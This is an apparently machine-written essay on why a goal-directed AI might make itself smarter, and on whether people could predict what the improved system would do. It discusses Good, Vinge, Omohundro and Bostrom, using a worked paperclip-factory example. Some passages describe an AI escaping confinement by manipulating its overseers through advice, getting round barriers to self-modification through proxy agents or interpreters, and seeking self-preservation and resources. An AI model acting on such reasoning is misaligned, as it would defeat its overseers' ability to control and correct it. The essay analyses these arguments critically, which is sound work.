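# Why an AI might seek to make itself smarter, and whether people can predict what a smarter AI will do

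## The two questions and their first statements, 1965 to 1993

An artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues a goal may reach it more reliably if it first makes itself more intelligent. This raises two questions: whether an AI would seek to improve itself, and whether people could predict what the improved system would do. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known early argument that machines could design better machines. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, introduced the most famous image of the prediction problem in 1983 and wrote a full essay on the problem in 1993.

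Suppose the owner of a small factory puts an AI in charge and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI could order wire immediately, or it could first spend a month and much of its budget on faster computers and better planning software for itself. Would it choose to improve itself first? If it did, could the owner, who had been able to follow the original system's plans, predict what the improved system would do?

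This system's final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake, is to make paperclips. Getting wire and getting money are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve a final goal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions by their likely results. Calling a paperclip AI an agent doesn't imply that it has feelings or cravings.

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the final goal; in the factory it is simply the count of paperclips. For each action *a* the agent multiplies the utility *U(o)* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

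EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The AI then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a proven machine has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 boxes of clips and otherwise none, while an experimental one has a 50% chance of producing 2,000 and otherwise none. The totals are 900 and 1,000, so the AI buys the experimental machine. Rewriting its own planning software is another possible action, which also has an expected number of boxes. The question of motive is whether that number would tend to be the highest.

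Self-improvement means that an AI raises its own capability, either by changing itself or by building a more capable system. The resulting system is its successor. Self-improvement is recursive when each improved version makes the next improvement. The AI company Anthropic uses a narrower definition, which appears in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* and requires a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The broad definition is meant to leave that open, because the factory's AI might upgrade its own software or commission a replacement, and the owner would face much the same problem either way.

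Alignment is the match between a system's goals and those of whoever made it, human or AI. If the owner wanted a profitable business and the AI tries only to increase the number of clips, the AI is misaligned, even though it does exactly what the owner told it to. A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, who already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012) reprints the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. What Good added was a particular mechanism, and Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it. Laid out as separate steps, the argument is this:

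1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

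Much of Good's argument depends on his definition of the machine, which has to outdo people at everything. That includes designing machines, so by definition it can out-design human engineers. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette, about present-day talk of superintelligence, that when something holds "by definition", sceptics will suspect that the premises have assumed the conclusion. His remark also fits Good's argument. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, and said that his conclusions were mostly opinions.

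He did have an argument about cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described a similar progression that started lower, from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and then to "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. These are guesses, but it is reasonable to think that engineers would have no natural reason to stop at the human level.

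The weakest join is between steps 3 and 4. "Even better machines" can mean machines better than those that people design, or machines better than the designer itself. Only a machine that can do the latter starts a chain, and a chain that starts may still peter out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who sorted these ideas into schools for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), stated the missing condition as a number, by analogy with nuclear fission: each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average *k*. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

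1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which comes to 1/(1 − k) when *k* is below one. At *k* = 0.5 the whole process yields two improvements and stops. At *k* = 0.9 it yields ten. At one or above the sum has no ceiling, and only physical limits would end the growth. Good's argument contains no estimate of anything like *k*, and the word "unquestionably" covers the gap.

Step 4 also moves from what the machine *could* do to what *would* happen. For the explosion to occur, the machine must design its successor, and nothing in the five steps gives it a reason to. In Good's earlier versions, people provide the reason. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In the 1962 version, people educate the machine, explain to it how it is built and then ask it to design a bigger and much more economical one.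 Zittrain's 2026 explanation of recursive self-improvement also begins with somebody asking a current AI to create a better one. These accounts explain how an explosion might start in a laboratory where people want one, but not how one might start in the paperclip factory, whose owner asked only for paperclips.

Good came close to the question of motive once, when he mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to be put out of a job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome "even if machines can be egotistical", since such a machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". His reply removes a reason to refuse, at least if a machine that has changed out of all recognition still counts as the machine that wanted to keep its job, but it supplies no reason to go ahead. The same paper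 contains a principle that could have supplied one. In a passage on perception, Good called maximizing expected utility the "principle of rationality", and added that a reasoner must also allow for the effort of handling information and theorizing. He never applied the principle to a machine deciding whether to make its own theorizing easier or better.

The proviso about docility deserves as much attention as the explosion. Good did not claim to know how people would control an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the machine to tell them, so his solution depends on the same system that creates the problem. A docile machine would give honest advice, but one that was not docile might give advice that looked the same, and people less intelligent than the machine would have to tell the two apart. In 1959 he had addressed the machines' goals directly. He wrote that the result could be utopia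 or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This aim is now called alignment, but Good offered no method for achieving it. In 1965 he wrote that the machine's value to the world would be enormous "although the sign is uncertain", even though he began the same paper by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

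Good wrote about prediction only in passing, but his remarks suggest he thought people could foresee what the first ultraintelligent machine would be like, though not the machines it would design. The first machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does, and a theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He declined to say anything about the machines it would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also wrote that the intelligence explosion would change society in "an unimaginable way".

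### The story that Vinge could not write

Vinge reached the same limit while writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that in 1962, during his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The plot called for experiments on chimpanzees before the experiment on the human hero. Vinge described it to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. He wrote that part first, as "Bookworm, Run!", and put off what he called "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story.

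Vinge never wrote the important story. In a note to a later collection, he reported that he once tried something similar and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took the lesson seriously. He had tried to extrapolate straightforwardly from existing technology and had reached a point beyond which he could not continue.

An author can write the chimpanzee hero of "Bookworm, Run!" because he still thinks like a frightened, book-loving child, even with the American government's central files at his command. The same amplification would make a human hero smarter than the author, who would still have to think up every plan the hero makes. Novelists can take a week over a decision that the hero makes in a second, and they can arrange the world so that the plan succeeds. These techniques can imitate a mind that is faster than the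 author's, but not one with better ideas than the author could reach in any amount of time. Campbell's second sentence makes sense as a remark about the latter kind of mind. Later writers condensed the point into Vinge's principle, the claim that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's exact choices would be as capable as that agent.

Vinge applied the lesson from fiction to history in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". A singularity is the point of extreme density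 inside a black hole, where the laws of science "and our ability to predict the future would break down", as Stephen Hawking put it in a passage quoted by a Long Now Foundation article.

### The essay of 1993

Vinge (1993) turned the image into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise as an AI, as a large computer network, as a human closely joined to a computer, or through biology. He also said it might never arise, because people might fail to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires.

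Vinge's case for a runaway rests on the speed of trial and error. Natural selection works by trial and error in the world itself, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and he saw "no reason" why their progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. In the mailing-list debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the brain, and that a century of ever faster computers had barely raised the growth rate. This objection counts against any simple link between processing speed and progress.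 It has less force against the view that computers matter little until they can do the thinking that research needs, which is how Hal Finney, another participant, read Vinge.

Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but avoided discussing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge denied that an ultraintelligent machine would be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He expected almost nothing to be familiar after the singularity, which he described as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that the first people to feel "an opaque wall across the future" had been science-fiction writers, whose work depends on extrapolation.

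K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed using physical barriers or built-in rules to confine such a system so that people could use its results safely. Vinge thought neither would hold. To show why barriers would fail, he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a narrow channel of data to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of your masters' time. Vinge called such a prisoner, a human-grade mind running fast, weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. As an illustration, he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience.

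The thought experiment makes a persuasive case that advice from a faster thinker is hard to vet, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on what they hear. The first assumption is natural for a person but needs an argument for an AI. A paperclip system, for example, would need some reason to think that leaving meant more paperclips. As for the second, the masters could stay safe by ignoring every message, though they would then have built the system for nothing. Vinge's economic argument against rules was that any strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, which human competition would then favour. The argument depends on how much less able the system would be, and he gave no evidence for that.

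### Three claims in one image

An opaque wall hides everything behind it equally well. Vinge's image therefore runs together at least three claims of very different strength:

- Unpredictable actions: people cannot say in advance which exact steps a smarter agent will take.
- Unpredictable outcomes: people cannot say in advance what state of the world those steps will bring about.
- Total ignorance: people can know nothing at all about such an agent or its effects.

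Campbell's letter supports only the claim about actions. The owner of the paperclip factory may have no idea what the improved AI will buy or build next and still have strong reason to expect a great many paperclips. It is also possible to predict an AI's actions but not their outcome. In Vinge's confinement story, the masters could forecast every word of the AI's helpful advice, or read it all, and still not foresee what following it would lead to. The claim of total ignorance entails the other two claims, but neither of them entails it.

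In his 2007 sorting of the schools, Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the advocate of what he called the Event Horizon school. He separated its core claim, that smarter minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction, from a strong claim. The strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable", because a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move. This conclusion is broader than its premise, since being unable to predict Deep Blue's moves doesn't prevent a person from predicting that it will win.

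Vinge's own forecasts suggest he did not believe that people can know nothing about what superhuman minds will do, though some of his sentences imply it. In his 1993 essay he predicted, among other things, that a confined superhuman mind would get out, that there would still be plenty of uses for automation of roughly human ability, and that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech. In the 1998 debate he made a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about the results, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson complained that this came to little more than saying that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a fair criticism of the milder claim, which is nevertheless much easier to defend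 than the claim of total ignorance.

In the debate, Finney argued against the claim that people can know nothing about how superhuman minds will behave. Those who held this view often said that such minds will be to us as we are to insects. Finney replied that insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly's instincts class a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people without understanding human society. People might likewise foresee some simple features of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thought behind it. The argument succeeds against the claim that nothing can be known, but it offers little reassurance beyond that, because insects developed their rules of thumb over countless generations alongside large animals, and people would meet a superintelligence without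 any such history.

Neither Good nor Vinge explained why an AI with some ordinary final goal would improve itself without being asked. Good relied on people to set the task, and Vinge relied on competition between people, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. Vinge came closest to giving a motive when he discussed immortality. He argued that a mind that lives for thousands of years must grow, because at the same capacity it would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. That reason applies to someone who wants to live forever, but a paperclip system doesn't have that goal. Vinge also asked how much fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with its original self. For an AI, the corresponding question is whether its successor would still have the goal of making paperclips. From 2007 on, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a general motive,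 starting from expected utility. The three claims about prediction still needed to be separated, and nobody who rejected the claim of total ignorance could yet say which facts about a smarter agent people could predict when they couldn't predict its plans.

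## Why an AI with a goal would want to be smarter, 2007 to 2014

In September 2007 Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build an AI that could improve itself, argued that an AI would try to do this without being asked. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, claimed that "any system which acts in a rational way will want to self-improve itself", because a better-designed system is better at achieving its goals, whatever they are. In 2012 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a weaker version of the claim and listed circumstances in which it fails.

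### Omohundro's premises

The shortest complete version of the argument is Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of ten minutes at the University of Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro called a system intelligent if it takes the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish its goal. He didn't care what the goal was or whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. His own example was a chess-playing robot, but the AI in the paperclip factory will do just as well:

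1. A sufficiently powerful system can change its own software or hardware, so these changes are among the actions that it compares.
2. An improvement to itself lasts, so its benefit accrues over the system's whole future.
3. The system will therefore look hard for such improvements and make them.
4. A harmful change lasts too, so the system will first study itself and make its goals explicit.
5. If a barrier prevents a useful change, getting round the barrier also serves the goal.

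The argument depends mostly on how long a self-change lasts. A shipment of wire makes one batch of clips, while a better planning program improves every batch from then on. In the published paper, Omohundro (2008) wrote that these changes can bring huge benefits "because they last forever". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this reasoning to gains in efficiency. The system has to discover and install an improvement only once, then benefits for the rest of its life, so it gains more the sooner it acts. "Forever" is an exaggeration, because an AI with a hundred days left to run gets at most a hundred days of benefit, and a better program that comes out next month may make this month's rewrite useless.

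Omohundro expected an AI to want to improve itself but to do so cautiously, because a harmful change could work against its present goal for years. Programmers may leave that goal implicit, scattered through the code. The factory's AI, for example, might count clips with a sensor at the end of the line. Before it rewrites the software around that sensor, it has to settle whether its goal is to make clips, sell clips or trigger the sensor. Later versions will make their own changes, so the AI has another reason to write the goal down clearly. Omohundro thought such care would usually be enough. The risk that a successor would end up with different goals anyway later became the basis of an argument that an AI would decline to improve itself.

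Omohundro considered whether designers could stop a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own machine code or by giving it a revulsion towards changing itself. He predicted that a powerful system would try to get around either measure. It might build proxy agents, which are separate systems that carry out the improved computations on its behalf. It might also write an interpreter, a program that runs on top of the original code and follows instructions the system can edit freely, so that it could change its behaviour without changing the original code. He called trying to block every such route "a hopeless task" and recommended working on the system's goals instead.

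He was right that a ban on one kind of act leaves other routes to the same result. An aversion to editing its own code gives an AI no reason to avoid hiring a cleverer assistant. But a goal could also count against any more capable successor, however the AI came by it, and then the AI would have as much reason to avoid hiring the assistant as to avoid editing itself. It would be hard to define "more capable", since a new database or a faster printer might qualify. Even when barriers can't prevent an improvement, they make it take more time and resources, and if it takes enough, the AI may end up with fewer clips than if it hadn't tried.

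### The expected utility theorem

To argue that an AI would weigh all its options on a single scale, Omohundro relied on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and that later economists extended. Roughly, an agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, with some utility function and some set of probabilities that it revises correctly as evidence comes in. Otherwise, it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. The original proofs began with axioms about rational choice. Omohundro thought it hard to insist that an AI with a complicated history would obey them, so he restated the result in terms of what an agent could lose by violating them, and called each such weakness a vulnerability.

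The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive round the loop all day, burning fuel, and think every leg an improvement. Inconsistent probabilities lead to a similar loss. Suppose the factory's AI gives a 60% chance that its wire will arrive on time and also a 60% chance that it won't. It would pay 60 boxes of clips for a ticket worth 100 boxes if the wire is on time, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the wire is late. Only one ticket can pay out, so the AI loses 20 boxes whatever happens. Economists call this a Dutch book; Omohundro's term was "Dutch bets".

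Evolution and competition remove such weaknesses only when a rival or a situation exposes them. Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours, then returned every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper. A system that can inspect its own design could search for such faults before anything exposes them, and would have an incentive to repair them if the repair took few enough resources. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems of very different designs would all converge on the rational agent described in economics textbooks.

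The theorem concerns consistency, though, and a consistent agent need not want to improve itself. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that utility functions can express any preferences that satisfy a few intuitive conditions, including a preference for histories in which AI systems don't spy, lie or manipulate. Similarly, an AI could rank every history in which it rewrites itself below every history in which it doesn't. It would have no circular preferences, and no bookmaker could profit from it. An AI has a motive to improve itself under the further assumption that its goal concerns results in the world, such as clips, which greater ability would help it to produce.

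Omohundro's reasoning is also close to circular. He used self-improvement to explain why systems become rational, and rationality to explain why they improve themselves. His argument has to start with a system that already has at least some ability to foresee the effects of its actions and reason about them. That is a modest requirement, but by his argument, a system that doesn't meet it has no reason to start improving itself.

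### Drives, goals or actions

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He explained in the Summit talk that a system doesn't have to follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, though holding back has an economic cost. For example, if the factory's owner adds a large penalty for each day offline to the AI's goal, the AI may keep its old software and make fewer clips than it could have.

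Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Nobody would say that a person has a drive to fill out a tax return, he noted, although filing taxes helps with almost anything else the person wants to do. He preferred to speak of instrumental goals. Hibbard rejected both terms. In his mathematical framework, an agent picks each action to maximize the sum of its future utility, with later utility counting for less, and it has no goals beyond the utility function. Anything else it does is simply an action, taken only when it raises expected utility. He called the unwelcome ones "unintended instrumental actions".

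Omohundro and Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. Hibbard's wording is useful because it makes clear that self-improvement doesn't compete with the AI's job, since the AI would have no reason to upgrade itself once upgrades stopped helping with that job. For an AI with limited computing power, however, the word "goal" does describe something real. Such an AI can't work out its best action afresh at every moment from all possible futures, so it would have to adopt an aim like "finish the new planning software" and keep to it for weeks.

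Hibbard acknowledged that his basic framework assumes enough computing power to finish all calculations within a single time step, and he developed another framework for agents that must evaluate increases in their own resources. The assumption about computing power matters because an agent that already finds the best possible plan at every step might want more information or machinery, but would gain nothing from reasoning better. An imperfect planner has a motive to become smarter because it has reason to think it is missing good plans, without knowing which ones.

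### Bostrom's version and its conditions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, so a highly intelligent system might care only about paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. His convergence thesis is more cautious than Omohundro's claim, which covered any rational system. Bostrom also warned that knowing an agent's instrumental goals doesn't reveal the particular steps it will take.

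Bostrom used "cognitive enhancement" to mean gains in rationality, intelligence or knowledge, and "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argued that these gains tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its goals. The value of a piece of information, a standard measure of how much it helps, is the expected utility of the best choice made with it minus that of the best choice made without it.

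The two clip-making machines from the factory show how information can be valuable to an AI. The proven machine offered an expected 900 boxes, and the experimental one 1,000, from an even chance of 2,000 or none. Suppose a test could reveal beforehand whether the experimental machine works. Half the time the AI would learn that it does and get 2,000 boxes. Otherwise it would buy the proven machine, for an expected 900. The average is 1,450, which is 450 more than the AI could expect without the test. The test therefore isn't worth running if it would reduce output by 500 boxes. Learning the machine's colour is worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the decision. In this model information never has negative value, but Bostrom noted that the model leaves out agents who value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and agents whose minds others can read.

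One can value intelligence in the same way, by weighing the difference it makes to what an agent does against the resources it requires. Most of Bostrom's exceptions follow from this. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for a better mind of its own. An agent may also prefer less intelligence if learning takes time and effort, or if a larger mind needs more storage and processing. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs as much. Ignorance can even help in dealings with others, because a purchasing agent that demonstrably doesn't know the owner's top price can't reveal it.

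Bostrom also drew a more cautious lesson from the Dutch book than Omohundro had. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Omohundro had taken into account the effort that repairs require, so the two disagree mainly about how often a repair is worthwhile. Some final goals reverse the motive. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. It also mentions a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take over. A more capable system then pursues the goal, as would have happened if the weaker AI had improved itself.

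At the other extreme, Bostrom described an agent that has fairly unbounded final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future to its preferences, including how the resources of space are used. He wrote that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. An AI in a small factory may well judge that it has no such prospect, but it can still gain a good deal from a more ordinary improvement.

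### A hundred days of paperclips

Suppose the AI makes 10 clips a day and has 100 days, after which nothing it makes will count. If it starts at once, it makes 1,000. If it first spends 20 days doubling its rate and makes nothing in that time, it has 80 days at 20 clips a day and makes 1,600. If it then spends another 10 days doubling its rate again, it has 70 days at 40 clips a day and makes 2,800.

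In general, let the horizon be *H* days and let an improvement take *c* days and multiply the rate by *m*. Improving first is better when *m*(*H* − *c*) is greater than *H*, which means when

H > c × m / (m − 1)

If doubling takes 20 days, the break-even horizon is 40 days. The original rate cancels out, so the horizon is the same for a factory that makes a million clips a day.

| Horizon | No improvement | One doubling (20 days) | Two doublings (30 days) |
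|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 days | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 60 days | 600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| 365 days | 3,650 | 6,900 | 13,400 |

With these figures, all three plans tie at 40 days. Starting work at once is best over a shorter horizon, and doing both doublings first is best over a longer one.

Whether an upgrade is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes and how much it raises the rate. With a horizon of 100 days, doubling the rate is worthwhile only if it takes less than 50 days. If 20 days of work raised the rate by only 10%, the AI would make 880 clips instead of 1,000, and it would need a horizon of more than 220 days to make more clips than it would have without the upgrade. An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making. If failure leaves the rate at 10, a one-in-four chance of doubling it is enough to break even,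 because a failed attempt loses only 20 days of ordinary production.

The AI may still have reason to improve itself after one or two rounds. Another doubling increases the total number of clips whenever the time left is more than twice the time the doubling takes. If every doubling took 20 days, the AI would do best to make no clips for 60 days while it completed three doublings, then make 80 a day for the remaining 40 days, for a total of 3,200. A fourth doubling would leave the total unchanged. An owner who checked on day 50 would find the production line idle, even though the AI was serving its goal as well as it could.

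Impatience weakens an AI's reason to improve itself. Bostrom gave a very high discount rate as one reason even a superintelligence might not invest in new technology. Suppose the AI values each day's clips 5% less than those of the day before. By day 20 a clip is worth 36% of a clip today, so twice as many clips are worth only 72% of the original number today. By day 30 a clip is worth 21%, so four times as many are worth 86%. This AI would decline both doublings even if it could run forever.

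A bounded goal can remove the motive for self-improvement when the AI can already reach it comfortably. If the owner wants 500 clips within the 100 days and any more are worth nothing, the AI can finish on day 50 without improving. If the order is for 1,200, it has to improve first. Bostrom saw a complication even when the goal is within easy reach, which he illustrated with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again and again, since each check slightly raises the probability that there really are 32. It will go on testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as nothing else offers a higher expected utility. By the same reasoning, an AI that is 98% sure of filling the order for 500 might upgrade itself to become 99% sure. Even a small penalty for using time and resources would stop this, so a target combined with such a penalty limits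 an AI more than a target alone.

The calculation assumes that doubling the AI's speed leaves its goal unchanged, and that the AI knows roughly what resources an improvement would take and how much it would help. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gave figures for these in any real system, so their arguments show that self-improvement can be worthwhile, but not how often it is. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the case so far "primarily philosophical" and began work on formal models.

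### Does the argument apply only to perfect maximizers?

Many critics deny that real AI systems are agents of the kind Omohundro described. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the argument that his drives don't apply to every design, and that the simplest remedy is not to build autonomous systems with animal-like goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, thought his nine-year-old nephew could understand the logic that a chess-playing robot has a reason to stay on because it can't play when it is switched off.

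The two sides are talking about different machines. An ordinary chess program compares moves on a board, and "buy a faster processor" isn't a legal move. However strong the program becomes, it never considers that option, so it never acquires a motive to choose it. Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its own plug, its hardware and the people around it. The objection holds for the chess program and shows that skill alone doesn't produce the motive, but it doesn't apply to a system that can represent changes to itself and knows how they would affect its goal.

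A commenter in the forum thread *It is more that a wide range of simple goals gives rise* accused Omohundro's defenders of switching between two theories, one that describes how real agents behave and one that supports his argument, and said they can't use both at once. Humans, after all, tend not to pursue these supposedly universal goals. Bostrom's conditions partly answer this objection. People rely on experts, much of what they could learn is irrelevant to them, and study is slow. A person who could double their thinking ability in 20 days would have a much stronger reason to do so than one who might gain 10% after a year of evening classes. But the accusation is fair against anyone who cites the theorem about perfectly consistent agents and then applies it to any system. The paperclip calculation works even for an agent that isn't perfectly consistent, as long as it cares about results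 some way into the future, recognizes an improvement as an option and judges that the gain outweighs the drawbacks. The more fully an agent has these features, the more secure the conclusion.

Others suspect that the idea projects human ambition onto machines. One critic in the 2023 survey insists that an AI must *care* before it can have goals at all, which would involve striving and seeking. Omohundro's language encouraged this suspicion. He compared his chess robot to a human sociopath, and he cited the $8 billion a year that people spend on self-help to support the claim that self-improvement is a kind of "force of nature". That figure is poor evidence about an AI, because people buy self-help books for comfort, status and other reasons that a paperclip system lacks.

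The argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Bostrom warned against expecting human-like passions in machines before he argued for convergence, and the calculation above doesn't include a wish to be clever. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) makes the same point using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. A saw must be hard if it is to cut wood, but it has no desire to be hard. On this view, makers impose an AI's ends from outside, through design, training and deployment, and those ends make certain means necessary. Self-improvement, however, often isn't strictly necessary. A paperclip AI needs wire, but it can often make paperclips without getting smarter. Whether improvement is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes and how long the AI has to benefit from it.

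In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark questioned a different assumption, that the agent has a fixed and well-defined final goal. He summarized the argument as saying that an agent has an incentive to improve its hardware, software and model of the world, and an incentive to retain its goals. He thought the two might conflict. For example, an AI told to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven might learn enough about people to conclude that there are no souls, which would leave it without a usable goal. Tegmark suspected that many human goals are similarly ill-defined. A goal of making paperclips is clearer, but an inventive system would still eventually have to decide whether a microscopic loop of wire counts as a paperclip.

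Tegmark also compared an AI's programmed goal to the "goal" of human genes, which people understand and then frustrate by using contraceptives. But as he wrote, people are loyal to their own preferences and never felt any loyalty to the genetic goal behind them. The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. It shows that a process that shapes an agent can fail to give the agent the process's own aim, but it doesn't show an agent giving up a final goal it had.

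### What trained language models share with Omohundro's agent

A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to give better answers, by rewarding good ones. Developers can connect one to a program that lets it run software, search the web and work through a task in many steps. Such a system meets some of Omohundro's premises well. It can write out a plan, compare ordering wire today with buying better software first, and discuss its own construction in general terms. If it has access to computers, it can also write code, including code for training other models. Building a successor is a form of self-improvement, so a system with this access, unlike the ordinary chess program, has the option of improving itself.

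A language model's goals fit the premises less well. Nobody writes a utility function into the model, and the nearest thing it has to a final goal is often a sentence in its instructions. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel calls a goal "stored" if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere, and notes that such a goal is easy to delete. Whether a goal is "stable" is a stricter test, which depends on what happens to the goal when the system deliberately changes itself. An instruction to make paperclips is automatically a stored goal, but it isn't necessarily a stable one. Reading the instruction also can't show whether training has given the model lasting goals of its own. Training doesn't guarantee consistent preferences either, since a model may rank the same two options differently when the request is reworded.

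Whether the premise about lasting benefit holds depends on how people deploy the model. In ordinary use, its internal settings don't change as it works, so whatever it figures out in one conversation is gone in the next unless it can save notes or code. Most of its tasks are also short and bounded. On a two-hour task, doubling its speed saves time only if making the improvement takes less than an hour. That might justify writing a small helper program, but hardly training a successor. An operator would create most of the missing conditions for a lasting benefit by giving the system a permanent memory, control over its own software and months to pursue an open-ended target.

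A model might show the same behaviour without this reasoning. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* suggests that an AI optimizing for some result may also change an internal property of its own that affects that result, even if it has no explicit model of the connection. Something similar could happen in training if engineers reward success on long tasks. They may strengthen a habit of building better tools first, because models with that habit succeed more often. Models would then behave as Omohundro predicted, but without the self-study and explicit goals he assumed. This remains a conjecture about training, and Fourie, who takes the wider risk from instrumental goals seriously, describes the empirical evidence for them as limited.

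## Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve but not what it will do, from 2008

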